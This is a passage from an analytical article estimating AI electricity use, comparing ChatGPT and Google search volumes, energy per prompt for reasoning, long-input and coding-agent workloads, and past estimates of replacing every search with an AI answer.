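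Those numbers would mean that between 43% and 79% of the estimated 4.3 to 6.4 billion messages now trigger a web search, though only 24% of messages were requests for information in mid-2025. In April 2025 OpenAI reported a billion web searches in a week through ChatGPT (The Decoder's *ChatGPT search hits a billion weekly queries*), or 143 million a day, about 1% of Google's volume. Reaching 2.7 billion a day would require a nineteenfold increase in a year and a half.

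Some of that increase is believable. Fry said ChatGPT now searches the web for questions about health and finance, which it might once have answered from its training. But OpenAI may also have divided by an old count for Google. A fifth of 9 billion is 1.8 billion, which would fit the likely number of messages better. Or OpenAI may have counted web searches, although Fry spoke of questions, and one question can cause several searches. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison, so the claim is best read as a sign of rapid growth.

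Southern (2026) observed in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that traffic data gives a different picture. Stox counted 190 times as many visitors to websites from Google as from ChatGPT. This ratio is close to SparkToro's 210 but doesn't support it, because it measures only the visitors each service sends to other websites. A search engine mostly returns links, while a chatbot usually answers the question itself, so ChatGPT could handle as many questions as Google and still send websites far fewer visitors.

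### Whether prompts replace searches

There is some evidence that people prompt ChatGPT where they would otherwise have searched. *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) reports on a research paper that linked wider access to ChatGPT's search function with a 9% fall in conventional searching. This before-and-after comparison is much better evidence than the size of either service, because it measures a drop in searching.

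Yet Google's total has gone up. The traffic-measurement firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). Graphite's *Five Percent* found no downward trend in visits to Google or to search engines as a whole, and concluded that chatbots had enlarged the market. Pichai said in July that AI Mode was increasing the number of searches.

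These findings are compatible. People with access to ChatGPT may search less than they otherwise would have, while Google gains searches from new users, new features and a broader definition of a search. This means that most chatbot use so far has come on top of search, so an analyst who subtracts one search for every prompt will overestimate the energy saving, probably by a lot.

### When one request is not one query

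Some requests count as both prompts and searches. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may rewrite the prompt into several search queries, Superlines notes. It probably sends many of these to Bing and others to OpenAI's own index, according to The Verge, and there is speculation that some go to Google. One message can cause three or four conventional searches, so a chatbot that replaces a person's search may be running searches for them. Such a prompt uses energy for both the written answer and the lookups, so it can't use less than a conventional search unless the lookups use very little.

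Conversely, a person who types a few words into Google expecting links may get an AI Overview without asking for one. Google counts this as one search, and a count of chatbot prompts would leave it out, even though a language model has run. If half of 13.7 billion daily searches produced such an answer (the real share is unknown), Google Search would generate almost 7 billion AI answers a day, more than the highest estimate for ChatGPT's messages.

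Both counts also leave out software that uses a model through an API. Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for API customers in the third quarter of 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, according to Rijo. That was more than four times as many as a year earlier. The total almost certainly includes input as well as output, so dividing it by 500 tokens per answer doesn't give a valid count of answers. That division would give 92 billion answers a day, nearly seven times the number of Google searches.

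Even so, Google's API may generate more tokens than ChatGPT does. At 500 tokens per answer, ChatGPT's estimated 4.3 to 6.4 billion messages a day would produce 2.1 to 3.2 trillion tokens. If only a tenth of Google's API tokens were output, that output would come to 4.6 trillion tokens a day from one company's business customers, and most of it would not be in response to messages people typed into a chatbot.

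## Prompts that do far more work than a search

The figure of about 0.3 Wh per prompt applies to a short question and an answer of a few hundred words. Some prompts take ten times as much energy, and some take hundreds of times as much. Energy use can rise because the model reasons at length before it answers, reads a long document first, or works inside an agent that calls it repeatedly. A count of prompts doesn't show how many need this extra computing.

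### Long reasoning

A reasoning model's energy use rises roughly in line with the length of the text it writes, most of which the user never sees. For very long answers it rises faster, because the chips keep intermediate results for all the text so far, and the longer the text, the fewer users' requests fit in memory together. In one set of benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues use, a server running Llama 3.1 405B wrote 4,572 tokens a second when each answer was 2,048 tokens long, but only 2,911 when each was 4,096. If the server drew the same power in both cases, each token in the longer answers took 57% more energy.

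Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.91 Wh per answer when the median answer is 5,000 tokens long, with the middle half of estimates between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. They had no benchmarks for answers much longer than 4,000 tokens and assumed that servers would not slow down further beyond that length, so 3.91 Wh is probably too low for the H100 chips they modelled. Newer chips use less energy. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh per answer for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B200, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on the H100.

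Everyday questions may need much less reasoning than that. For an analysis in early 2025, Epoch AI tested five questions from the author's chat history. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini wrote about 1,400 tokens per answer, compared with 540 for GPT-4o. At the same energy per token, such an answer would take under 1 Wh. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, cites a far higher ratio from the AI Energy Score project, which found that reasoning takes about 30 times as much energy on average and 113 times as much for the worst queries. But that project runs one request at a time, so its ratio may not hold for a busy service.

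A minority of long answers can account for most of the energy chatbots use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day use 0.7 GWh, rising to 1.7 GWh if 10% of them are long. Those 100 million long queries use about 10 Wh each, or 1 GWh in total, which is about 60% of the day's energy. They chose 10% because long queries then account for roughly half of all tokens, as on OpenRouter. Since OpenRouter's customers are developers, long queries could well be less common among ordinary chatbot users. Oviedo and colleagues also expect better models, software and chips to reduce the 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh.

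### Long inputs

A model processes all the input tokens in parallel, so each takes less energy than a token of the answer. Processing the input takes negligible energy for a typed question, but not for a long document. The model also relates each token to all the earlier ones, and doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the work.

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a short paper, uses around 2.5 Wh. Its estimate for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages, was almost 40 Wh. The system uses this energy only once per document, because it stores the results and reuses them for follow-up questions.

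Those estimates are almost certainly too high now. Epoch AI pointed out at the time that Google already offered inputs of over a million tokens, which would hardly have been practical without a more efficient method. Epoch AI's later article *Is a compute crunch coming?* makes a rough update possible. It estimates that the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, all running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, could together generate about 500 million tokens a second if each request had 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

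500 million tokens per second ÷ 1,000 tokens per request = 500,000 requests per second

3.4 million chips ÷ 500,000 requests per second = 6.8 chip-seconds per request

That is 3.8 Wh at an assumed 2,000 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the server and building. The same calculation for an 8,000-token input gives 0.09 Wh. A long document therefore takes a tenth of the 2025 estimate or less, at least for this model on new chips that are always busy. The leading closed models are probably bigger. Epoch AI notes that the price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, and guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin. If energy use were proportional to cost, which is only loosely true, the long input would take about 14 Wh on GPT-5.5, still well under the 2025 estimate of 40 Wh.

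### Why agents reread so much

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a loop, which a person may start by typing a single sentence. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent's software carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes the next step.

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) found that a Claude Code conversation already contained about 22,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before he typed anything. When he typed "Familiarize yourself, please!", the agent made a series of model calls to look through his files, and each call included those 22,000 tokens.

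In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step, and rereads the whole conversation on every call. By the 50th call, the conversation is 118,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 3.45 million tokens in total, about 97% of which were repeats. Doubling the number of calls to 100 more than triples the total, to 11.9 million.

Agents would use far more computing and energy without caching. The system stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and the next call reads them from memory instead of computing them again. These "cache reads" take less energy per token than fresh input, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less.

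### Hausfather's eight weeks

The most detailed published account of one person's agent use is *The real energy use of agentic AI*, written for The Climate Brink by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. He went through the logs that Claude Code kept on his computer from 31 May to 25 July 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, or about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of the tokens, and the text the model wrote made up only 0.4%.

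Hausfather's token counts are exact after he corrected for repetition in the log. The log repeats each call's count on several lines, so adding up all the lines gives about 2.2 times the true total. To convert tokens into energy, he assumed the factors proposed by Bistline and colleagues, 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, plus 10% for the building. He also assumed that a cache read takes 10% of the energy of fresh input, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price for it.

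His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over the eight weeks, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290), roughly 600 times Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by a chatbot's energy use per prompt would have given 0.3 kWh.

Fast Company Middle East misreported Hausfather's figure as a median of 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt, which would run an average American home for about five days. The correct figure is a mean of 150 watt-hours.

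### Why cached tokens drive the range

Hausfather gets the low end of his range by assuming that a cache read takes 1% of the energy of fresh input, and the high end by assuming 25%. Readers can repeat the calculation using his rounded token shares.

| Energy of a cache read, relative to fresh input | Cache reads | Fresh input and output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 kWh | 54 kWh | 65 kWh |
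| 10% | 108 kWh | 54 kWh | 162 kWh |
| 25% | 270 kWh | 54 kWh | 324 kWh |

Cache reads account for two-thirds of the energy, even at a tenth of the normal rate, because there are so many of them. The text the model writes accounts for about 8%. Oviedo and colleagues suggest approximating an agent's energy from its output tokens, but for a user like Hausfather that would leave out nearly all of the energy.

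A flat percentage is also a crude way to count cache reads. To write each new token, the chips read the stored results for the entire conversation, so the energy depends on the lengths of both the conversation and the output. In Epoch AI's Kimi K2.6 example, the chips read about 265 megabytes for each token written in a conversation of 8,500 tokens. Hausfather's average call had about 230,000 tokens, which would mean reading about 7 gigabytes for each token written. A step that outputs two words uses far less energy than one that writes a whole program, though their cache reads in the log are similar.

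The true figure could lie outside 70 to 330 kWh, because the estimates of energy per token are uncertain too. Bistline and colleagues derived theirs from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt. Google hasn't published how many tokens that prompt involved, so they assumed 500 tokens, and that an output token uses three times as much energy as an input token. If the prompt involved 1,000 tokens, all of their estimates per token would halve, and so would Hausfather's total. Bistline and colleagues also add building overheads to a figure that already includes them.

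Hausfather checked his result against two other methods, Couch's and a tool called claude-carbon. The three methods are less independent than he says, because all three set the energy of a cache read at about 10% of that of fresh input, in line with its price. Couch based his other factors on Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input, which now looks several times too high.

Two outside checks on the factors give different results. Couch calculated that his own use came to about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year implies 85 megawatts, and Josh You of Epoch AI had separately put the company's inference at more than 80 megawatts. That suggests the factors aren't much too high. But the estimate for Kimi K2.6 is only about 0.03 Wh per thousand input tokens, a tenth of the factor Hausfather used. The first check probably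 deserves more weight because it covers Anthropic's actual models and idle machines, though it mixes subscription revenue with developer prices. Even at a tenth of Hausfather's figure, his average prompt would use 15 Wh, 50 times as much as an ordinary one.

### Lighter users and standard tasks

Hausfather says people like him are much heavier users than most. He often runs several agents at once, and one large geospatial analysis used 11 kWh in a day, compared with his daily average of 3 kWh. Couch, who works in software and also uses Claude Code for hours a day, got much lower figures per session and per prompt.

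| | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls in a median session | 24 | Over 100 |
| Tokens in a median session | 0.59 million | About 10 million |
| Energy of a median session | 41 Wh | About 600 Wh |
| Energy per typed prompt | About 8 Wh (5 prompts in the median session) | 150 Wh (mean) |
| Energy per day | 1.3 kWh (median) | 3.0 kWh (mean) |

The two men's estimates of energy per million tokens are close, at 69 and 53 Wh, so nearly all of the difference between their sessions comes from the number of tokens used. The difference in energy use is also much smaller per day than per session. Couch's typical day uses as much energy as 32 of his median sessions, probably because a few very long sessions account for most of his total.

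Differences in how people use AI don't explain every disagreement between estimates. Hausfather quotes a calculator by Andy Masley that gives about 459 Wh for an agent session of 100,000 tokens, or 4,590 Wh per million tokens. That is nearly 90 times Hausfather's own rate, though the two aren't comparable if the 100,000 refers to the length of the conversation rather than all the tokens processed.

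The Watershed paper supports the 150 Wh figure less than it first appears to. Hausfather writes that its chart gives 50 to 500 Wh for an agent task and spans more than five orders of magnitude across all kinds of AI work, but in the text, Bistline and colleagues write of "more than two orders of magnitude". They estimate that an agent makes 5 to 50 or more model calls per request, and they got their energy range for agents by multiplying a chatbot figure by a factor from AI Energy Score. Making 5 to 50 calls at 10 Wh each would use 50 to 500 Wh. The range is a reasonable guess at an agent's energy use rather than a measurement.

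*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much the work varies, although it measures tokens rather than energy. Eight models each attempted 500 real software problems four times. An average attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Most of the tokens used in the attempts were cache reads, so the energy ratio must be far lower. Hausfather's prompts used nearly 3,000 times the tokens of a simple chat exchange but only 600 times the energy.

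Token use varied widely even when the same model repeated the same problem. Of four attempts, the one that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Using more tokens didn't reliably help, because in high-token attempts the model often opened and edited the same files over and over. Token use also differed between models, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

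### Images and video

Most image and video models start with random noise and refine the whole picture in repeated passes, rather than writing tokens one after another. The energy they use depends on the picture's size, the number of passes and, for video, the length of the clip. The IEA estimates that a video can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of simple text. Given its 2026 figure of 0.05 Wh for a medium-length text answer, that would imply anywhere from 5 Wh to a few hundred Wh per video.

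Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a figure for the energy used to generate an image. ChatGPT generates 1.5 billion images a week, or about 214 million a day. Each image would have to take 6 to 9 Wh for these to use as much energy as all of ChatGPT's estimated 4.3 to 6.4 billion daily messages at 0.3 Wh each.

### How few agent prompts it takes

Suppose a service receives a billion prompts a day, and 2 million of them, or 0.2%, go to agents that use 150 Wh each. The agents use 300 megawatt-hours. The other 998 million prompts, at 0.3 Wh each, use 299. One prompt in 500 takes as much energy as all the rest. In general:

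break-even share = energy of an ordinary prompt ÷ (energy of an ordinary prompt + energy of an agent prompt)

| Energy of an agent prompt | Energy of an ordinary prompt | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Wh (Couch) | 0.3 Wh | 3.6% |
| 60 Wh (Hausfather's low estimate) | 0.3 Wh | 0.5% |
| 150 Wh (his central estimate) | 0.3 Wh | 0.2% |
| 290 Wh (his high estimate) | 0.3 Wh | 0.1% |
| 150 Wh | 0.73 Wh (the mean from Oviedo and colleagues, for a whole fleet) | 0.5% |

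If 1% of prompts went to agents and used 150 Wh each, while the rest used the ordinary 0.3 Wh, the average prompt would use 1.8 Wh and agents would account for 83% of the energy. The median would still be 0.3 Wh, so a company could accurately publish the same median two years in a row even if its average energy use per prompt had risen sixfold.

No large provider appears to publish the share of its prompts that go to agents. Hausfather cites Anthropic's finding that 97% of use through its API follows automation patterns, but that finding covers software customers and is weak evidence about people typing into a chatbot. New users of agents will probably start with small jobs, so 8 Wh may be a better guess for them than 150 Wh. The break-even share would then be several percent.

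### Tokens, tasks and hours as units

Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips when distance is what matters. Tokens are the obvious substitute, since companies already count them for billing. Epoch AI reports that Google processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3.1 quadrillion a month. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion a quarter for all providers, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Both totals have been growing roughly tenfold a year.

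These totals are only a very loose guide to energy use, because they almost certainly combine input, output and, in at least some cases, cache reads. With the Watershed factors, 13.3 quadrillion tokens would take 0.4 TWh if they were all cache reads, 4.3 TWh if all fresh input and 12.8 TWh if all output. Model size adds another large uncertainty. According to claude-carbon, which infers energy from prices, a token from Anthropic's largest models takes about seven times as much energy as one from its smallest. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

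Token totals also don't show how much useful work people got done. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. That is about 700 million per employee, or 40% of Hausfather's monthly rate, so his usage may be less unusual inside technology companies than outside them. But such totals can be inflated. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes reports of companies with internal leaderboards for token use, where some employees give agents pointless tasks to raise their numbers. In its experiments, agents also needed significantly more tokens to solve equally hard problems in less common programming languages than in Python.

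Energy per completed task would be closer to what people care about, but it would have to include failed attempts. If each attempt takes 100 Wh and half succeed, each completed task takes 200 Wh. Bai and colleagues found that all eight models used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on problems that all of them could, probably because the models are bad at stopping when an attempt is failing. It is harder to decide what counts as one task. Software experts had rated the same 500 problems by how long a developer would need, and these ratings predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. Bistline and colleagues considered emissions per completed task as a future unit but noted that nobody has an auditable way to measure the quality of the result.

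Energy per hour of use is easy to understand and to compare with that of appliances. If Couch's "few hours" of programming a day means four, he uses about 325 Wh an hour. This unit works reasonably well for one person with steady habits, but not for someone who starts five agents in parallel or leaves one running overnight, because the energy used then depends little on time spent at the keyboard.

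Forecasters would probably do best to count tokens separately by model and by type (fresh input, cache reads and output), with a measured energy figure for each. Bistline and colleagues ask providers to report energy per token for each model, with input and output listed separately. For cached tokens, they propose using factors disclosed by providers, where such factors exist.

### What an agent task replaces

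After one prompt, an agent may read web pages, write a program and test it. A search returns a list of links, and the person still has to do the rest. Comparing the agent with the search alone can therefore make the agent look wasteful when it isn't. The fair comparison is with the whole job, including the work the person does after searching.

Avoided searches make up little of the difference. At 0.3 Wh each, 150 Wh equals 500 searches, far more than most jobs involve. The person's own equipment matters more. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so three hours of work on it also takes 150 Wh, not counting office lighting and heating. An agent prompt that saves three hours of work could therefore save as much energy as it uses.

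*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tracking how many tokens an AI system needs to do what a person does in a workday. According to the post, some current agents for analysis and programming need from the low millions to the low tens of millions. At Hausfather's average rate, 2 to 20 million tokens use about 0.1 to 1.1 kWh, while his laptop would use 0.4 kWh in eight hours. By this rough measure, an agent and a person at a laptop use similar amounts of electricity for the same work.

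The agent saves electricity only if the programmer then switches the laptop off. A programmer who finishes three hours early will usually start on something else, so the agent's electricity use adds to the laptop's. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Hausfather's 170 kWh includes some games he made with his daughter, and it's unclear how many searches, if any, they replaced.

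## What would happen if every search became an AI answer

The replacement scenario excludes agents and assumes that a language model answers every web search. Published estimates of the electricity this would take have fallen from 29.2 TWh a year in 2023 to between 1.2 and 4 TWh a year now. Most of the fall comes from lower estimates of the energy per answer, but the analysts also used very different numbers of searches, and one team included efficiency gains that it expected but that had not yet happened.

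The first two results appear in de Vries's 2023 commentary. He based one on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of servers Google would need, and the other on an estimate from New Street Research, another research firm. The IEA published its own result in January 2024, and Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft published theirs in 2025. Spencer, Singh and colleagues produced a new result for the IEA in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* in April 2026.

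| Estimate | Searches a day | Energy per answer | Hardware | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, from SemiAnalysis, 2023 | 27.6 billion | 2.9 Wh | 512,821 Nvidia A100 servers at full power, without cooling | 29.2 TWh |
| De Vries, from New Street Research, 2023 | Not given | 6.9 Wh if there were 9 billion searches | 400,000 of the same servers at full power, without cooling | 22.8 TWh |
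| IEA, January 2024 | 9 billion | 2.9 Wh | The same servers, through the 2.9 Wh figure | Almost 10 TWh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 10 billion | 0.33 Wh | Newer H100 servers, with efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times | About 1.2 TWh |
| Spencer and colleagues for the IEA, 2026 | 10 billion | 1 Wh | None specified | About 3.6 TWh |

### Why 29 TWh and 10 TWh rest on the same energy per answer

The estimates of 29.2 TWh and almost 10 TWh both use 2.9 Wh per answer, a figure de Vries derived from SemiAnalysis's model of ChatGPT. The first estimate is about three times the second because it is based on about three times as many searches.

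Patel and Ahmad wrote that putting ChatGPT into every Google search would take 512,820.51 servers. They didn't show how they got there, but simple arithmetic on their published inputs reproduces the number:

320,000 searches a second × 86,400 seconds = 27.65 billion searches a day

27.65 billion searches ÷ 195 million ChatGPT responses = 141.785

3,616.9 servers for ChatGPT × 141.785 = about 512,820 servers

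The 3,616.9 is their 3,617 before rounding, calculated from the daily cost of $694,444. Using the same search count also gives their estimate that the answers would cost Google $36 billion a year. So they almost certainly just scaled up ChatGPT's servers, which leaves the energy per answer unchanged.

De Vries then converted the servers into electricity:

512,821 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year

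Dividing about 80 GWh a day by 27.65 billion daily searches gives 2.9 Wh per search. De Vries got his mistaken figure of 8.9 Wh by dividing the same total by only 9 billion, his own count of daily searches.

The IEA multiplied 2.9 Wh by 9 billion searches a day, which comes to 9.5 TWh a year. De Vries would have got the same total if he had used his own search count throughout. In Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he said that nine billion chatbot interactions a day would require as much power as Ireland. At 2.9 Wh each, they would require about a third as much.

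The New Street estimate is harder to judge because de Vries didn't report how many searches it assumed. He treated it as independent support, since 400,000 servers is fairly close to 512,821. If New Street assumed about 9 billion searches a day, then 6.9 Wh is the correct energy per answer for those servers. In that case, the two firms' totals were close by luck, because they disagreed by a factor of more than two about the energy per answer and by a factor of three about the number of searches.

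Both of de Vries's totals leave out cooling. He told Scientific American that cooling would add about 10% at Google and 50% at an average data centre. Adding Google's 10% raises the 29.2 TWh total to about 32 TWh.

### What "additional" meant in 2024

The IEA described its result as "almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year", in a sentence that S&P Global quoted. But if an AI answer replaces a search, Google no longer uses the 0.3 Wh that the search would have taken. The increase is then 2.6 Wh per search:

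2.6 Wh × 9 billion × 365 = 8.5 TWh

The IEA's figure would be right if Google still ran each search and added an AI answer, as it does with AI Overviews. The IEA may have meant this, since its report refers to "fully implementing AI" in search tools. However, it also predicted a tenfold increase in the tools' electricity demand, which fits better with AI answers replacing searches. Demand would rise from about 1 TWh to 9.5 TWh if AI answers replaced every search, and to 10.5 TWh if they were added to every search.

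The 1 TWh difference between these readings is small compared with the growth the IEA forecast. According to Open Legal Blog Archive, the same report expected data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies to use just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022. AI answers to every search would have accounted for about 3% of that increase.

### Why the newer results are lower

Oviedo and colleagues got an annual total of 1.2 TWh from the most favourable of four cases. They didn't publish annual totals for the other three, but these can be calculated from their daily figures.

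| Case, at 10 billion queries a day | Energy per billion queries | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, with efficiency gains | 0.33 GWh | 1.2 TWh |
| Ordinary answers, without them | 0.73 GWh | 2.7 TWh |
| One answer in ten is long, with efficiency gains | 0.8 GWh | 2.9 TWh |
| One answer in ten is long, without them | 1.7 GWh | 6.2 TWh |

Oviedo and colleagues counted only efficiency gains that companies had already introduced somewhere or were close to introducing, so some of these gains have probably spread since 2025. Still, the 1.2 TWh figure was a projection when they published it, and their estimate for the technology they had modelled was 2.7 TWh.

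The 1.2 TWh estimate is about 24 times lower than de Vries's 29.2 TWh. A factor of 2.8 comes from assuming fewer searches, 4 from a lower estimate of the energy per answer, and 2.2 from expected efficiency gains. The gap is therefore not all technical progress. It partly reflects a correction to the search count, and the factor of 4 is partly due to the 2.9 Wh estimate assuming very long answers.

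The IEA's 2026 result is higher than Microsoft's because its authors rounded up. Spencer and colleagues started from the published figures for Gemini and ChatGPT, 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, and then allowed "a generous blended average of 1 Wh" to cover reasoning, images and other heavier work. They multiplied this by 10 billion queries a day, a count they took from Oviedo and colleagues:

1 Wh × 10 billion × 365 = 3.65 TWh

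The IEA's executive summary is less careful, giving "less than 4" TWh as the electricity needed to do all conventional searches with "simple AI text queries". Simple text queries at 0.24 to 0.34 Wh each would need only 0.9 to 1.2 TWh, so the summary overstates their electricity use by a factor of three or four.

The search count, by contrast, is too low. Google alone handles about 13.7 billion searches a day, and at 1 Wh each these would use 5 TWh a year, slightly over 1% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. The IEA's claim that the total stays under 1% holds for simple text but narrowly fails for the heavier mix that the IEA calculated.

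### The scenario with Google's own search count

Google's total of 5 trillion searches a year comes from a post for advertisers, Srinivasan's *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (2025). The table shows that total multiplied by three estimates of the energy used per AI answer.

| Energy per answer | What the figure describes | Electricity per year | Average power | Compared with Alphabet's data centres in 2025 |
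|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | Google's median Gemini text prompt | 1.2 TWh | 137 MW | 3% |
| 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky's typical response, with a share of model development | 3.0 TWh | 342 MW | 7% |
| 3.9 Wh | Median long reasoning answer, from Oviedo and colleagues | 19.5 TWh | 2.2 GW | 46% |

These totals are for the answers alone, before subtracting the energy used by any searches they replace. At 0.3 Wh each, 5 trillion searches a year use 1.5 TWh. Replacing them all with answers at 0.24 Wh each would save 0.3 TWh a year. If a conventional search now takes only 0.05 Wh, the same replacement would add almost 1 TWh a year.

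Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, provide a check on the middle row. They projected that OpenAI's GPT-4o would handle 772 billion queries in 2025, about 15% of Google's yearly searches, and use 391 to 463 GWh. That is 0.5 to 0.6 Wh per query, or 2.5 to 3 TWh for 5 trillion queries. The query total is a projection from user growth, but it cancels out when scaling, so only the energy per query matters.

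The bottom row is probably too low, because it uses a median. Long answers in the same simulation average about 10 Wh each, including spare machines and networks. Five trillion of them would use around 50 TWh, more than all of Alphabet's data centres used in 2025. Spencer and colleagues estimate that an agent using a reasoning model needs 50 Wh, for the chips alone, to complete a moderate task of four to six model calls. If every search started such a task, the total would reach 250 TWh, about half of what the world's data centres use.

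The estimated energy use depends far more on what counts as an AI answer than on the number of searches. Plausible search counts differ by a factor of two or three, while the energy per answer can vary by a factor of 200. For short text answers, which most people picture when they imagine a chatbot replacing a search engine, the total is probably between 1 and 5 TWh a year. The scenario is useful for establishing that order of magnitude for one use of AI.

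Human reading speed also limits how much electricity text answers could use. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) pointed out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. At 0.3 Wh per answer, 485 TWh a year would power about 740 answers a day for each of roughly 6 billion adults.

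The growth in Google's electricity use is close to de Vries's worst case for AI search, but it is not evidence that his scenario was an accurate forecast. The company used 18.3 TWh in 2021, according to de Vries, and its parent used 43.6 TWh in 2025, a rise of about 25 TWh. If every Google search in 2025 had produced an ordinary text answer at 0.24 to 0.6 Wh, those answers would account for only 5 to 12% of the rise. Most of it must have come from something else, such as training, cloud customers or video.

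### What the early authors thought of it

Patel and Ahmad wrote that Google buying half a million servers for search was "never going to happen." They called the scenario a "fun thought experiment" that assumed no improvements in software or hardware. They were writing about Google's profits, and noted that Google had built its chatbot, Bard, on a smaller version of its language model because the full-size models would have reduced the profit on each search too much.

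De Vries gave two practical reasons why his worst case was unlikely. First, the servers would cost about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year over three years, compared with his estimate of about $42 billion for Google Search's annual operating profit. Second, Nvidia couldn't have supplied them quickly. It was expected to deliver 100,000 AI servers in 2023, and at that rate Google's order would have taken up five years of output.

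In the same interview he described an even larger scenario, in which people "do everything on AI" and every data centre uses ten times as much energy. He called this unrealistic too. The arithmetic is also wrong, because the factor of ten compares a chatbot answer with a search, and data centres do many other things, such as storing files and streaming films, that a chatbot answer can't replace.

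Money is no longer the obstacle it was when de Vries wrote, since the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA. The supply of AI hardware has also grown, although the IEA still reports shortages of the memory that AI chips need. Google now shows AI answers to most of its Search users, and cheaper models probably did more than bigger budgets to make that possible. De Vries had explicitly assumed 2023 hardware and software throughout.

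### A fixed number of searches

Every version of the scenario assumes that people would search just as often if they got written answers. Patel and Ahmad expected them to search somewhat less, because a better answer would save them a second search.

Google, by contrast, credits AI with increasing searches. Srinivasan wrote that the number of commercial queries had risen since the launch of AI Overviews. In the Daily Tribune's *Google powers up in scam war* (2026), a Google vice president for advertising attributed the growth in searches partly to the company's investment in AI. Both were addressing advertisers, who want to hear that people are searching more, and neither gave a percentage.

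The estimate scales in proportion to the number of searches. If AI answers led people to search 20% more, the middle estimate would rise from 3.0 to 3.6 TWh. A change in the average length of an answer could easily have a larger effect.

### One answer for each search

The scenario assumes exactly one AI answer per search. But a person who types the name of their bank to reach its website doesn't need a written answer, and someone planning a holiday may ask five follow-up questions. Nobody outside Google has the data to say whether the average should be higher or lower than one.

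It also assumes that the answer makes the search unnecessary, although a chatbot often runs several searches before it answers. Suppose each answer takes 0.24 Wh to write and uses three searches. At 0.05 Wh per search, the total for 5 trillion answers is about 2 TWh. At the old figure of 0.3 Wh per search, the total is 5.7 TWh, and the searches use almost four times as much energy as the writing.

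### No reuse of answers

Search engines could store AI answers, as they already store results for popular searches, and show the same answer to everyone who asks the same thing. In the replacement scenario, however, the model writes a new answer for every search.

Reusing answers could save a lot of energy. In *Debbie Weinstein's remarks at OMR Germany*, Weinstein, a Google executive, said that 15% of each day's searches are brand new. If Google could reuse an answer for the other 85%, which repeat earlier searches, it would have to generate only 750 billion answers a year. At 0.24 Wh each, those would use 0.18 TWh.

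Google can't get near that limit in practice. The earlier search may be years old, and an answer about the weather or a share price goes out of date within hours or minutes. Answers can also depend on the person's location. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's results for 11,500 queries and found that AI Overviews were less consistent when the same query ran twice. This suggests that Google generates at least some of them anew for each search, though a stored answer could also have expired between the two runs.

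Google hasn't published how often it reuses an AI answer. If it reused answers for a third of all searches, and showing a stored answer took almost no energy, the 3.0 TWh estimate would fall to 2.0 TWh.

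## What the comparison can tell forecasters of data-centre demand

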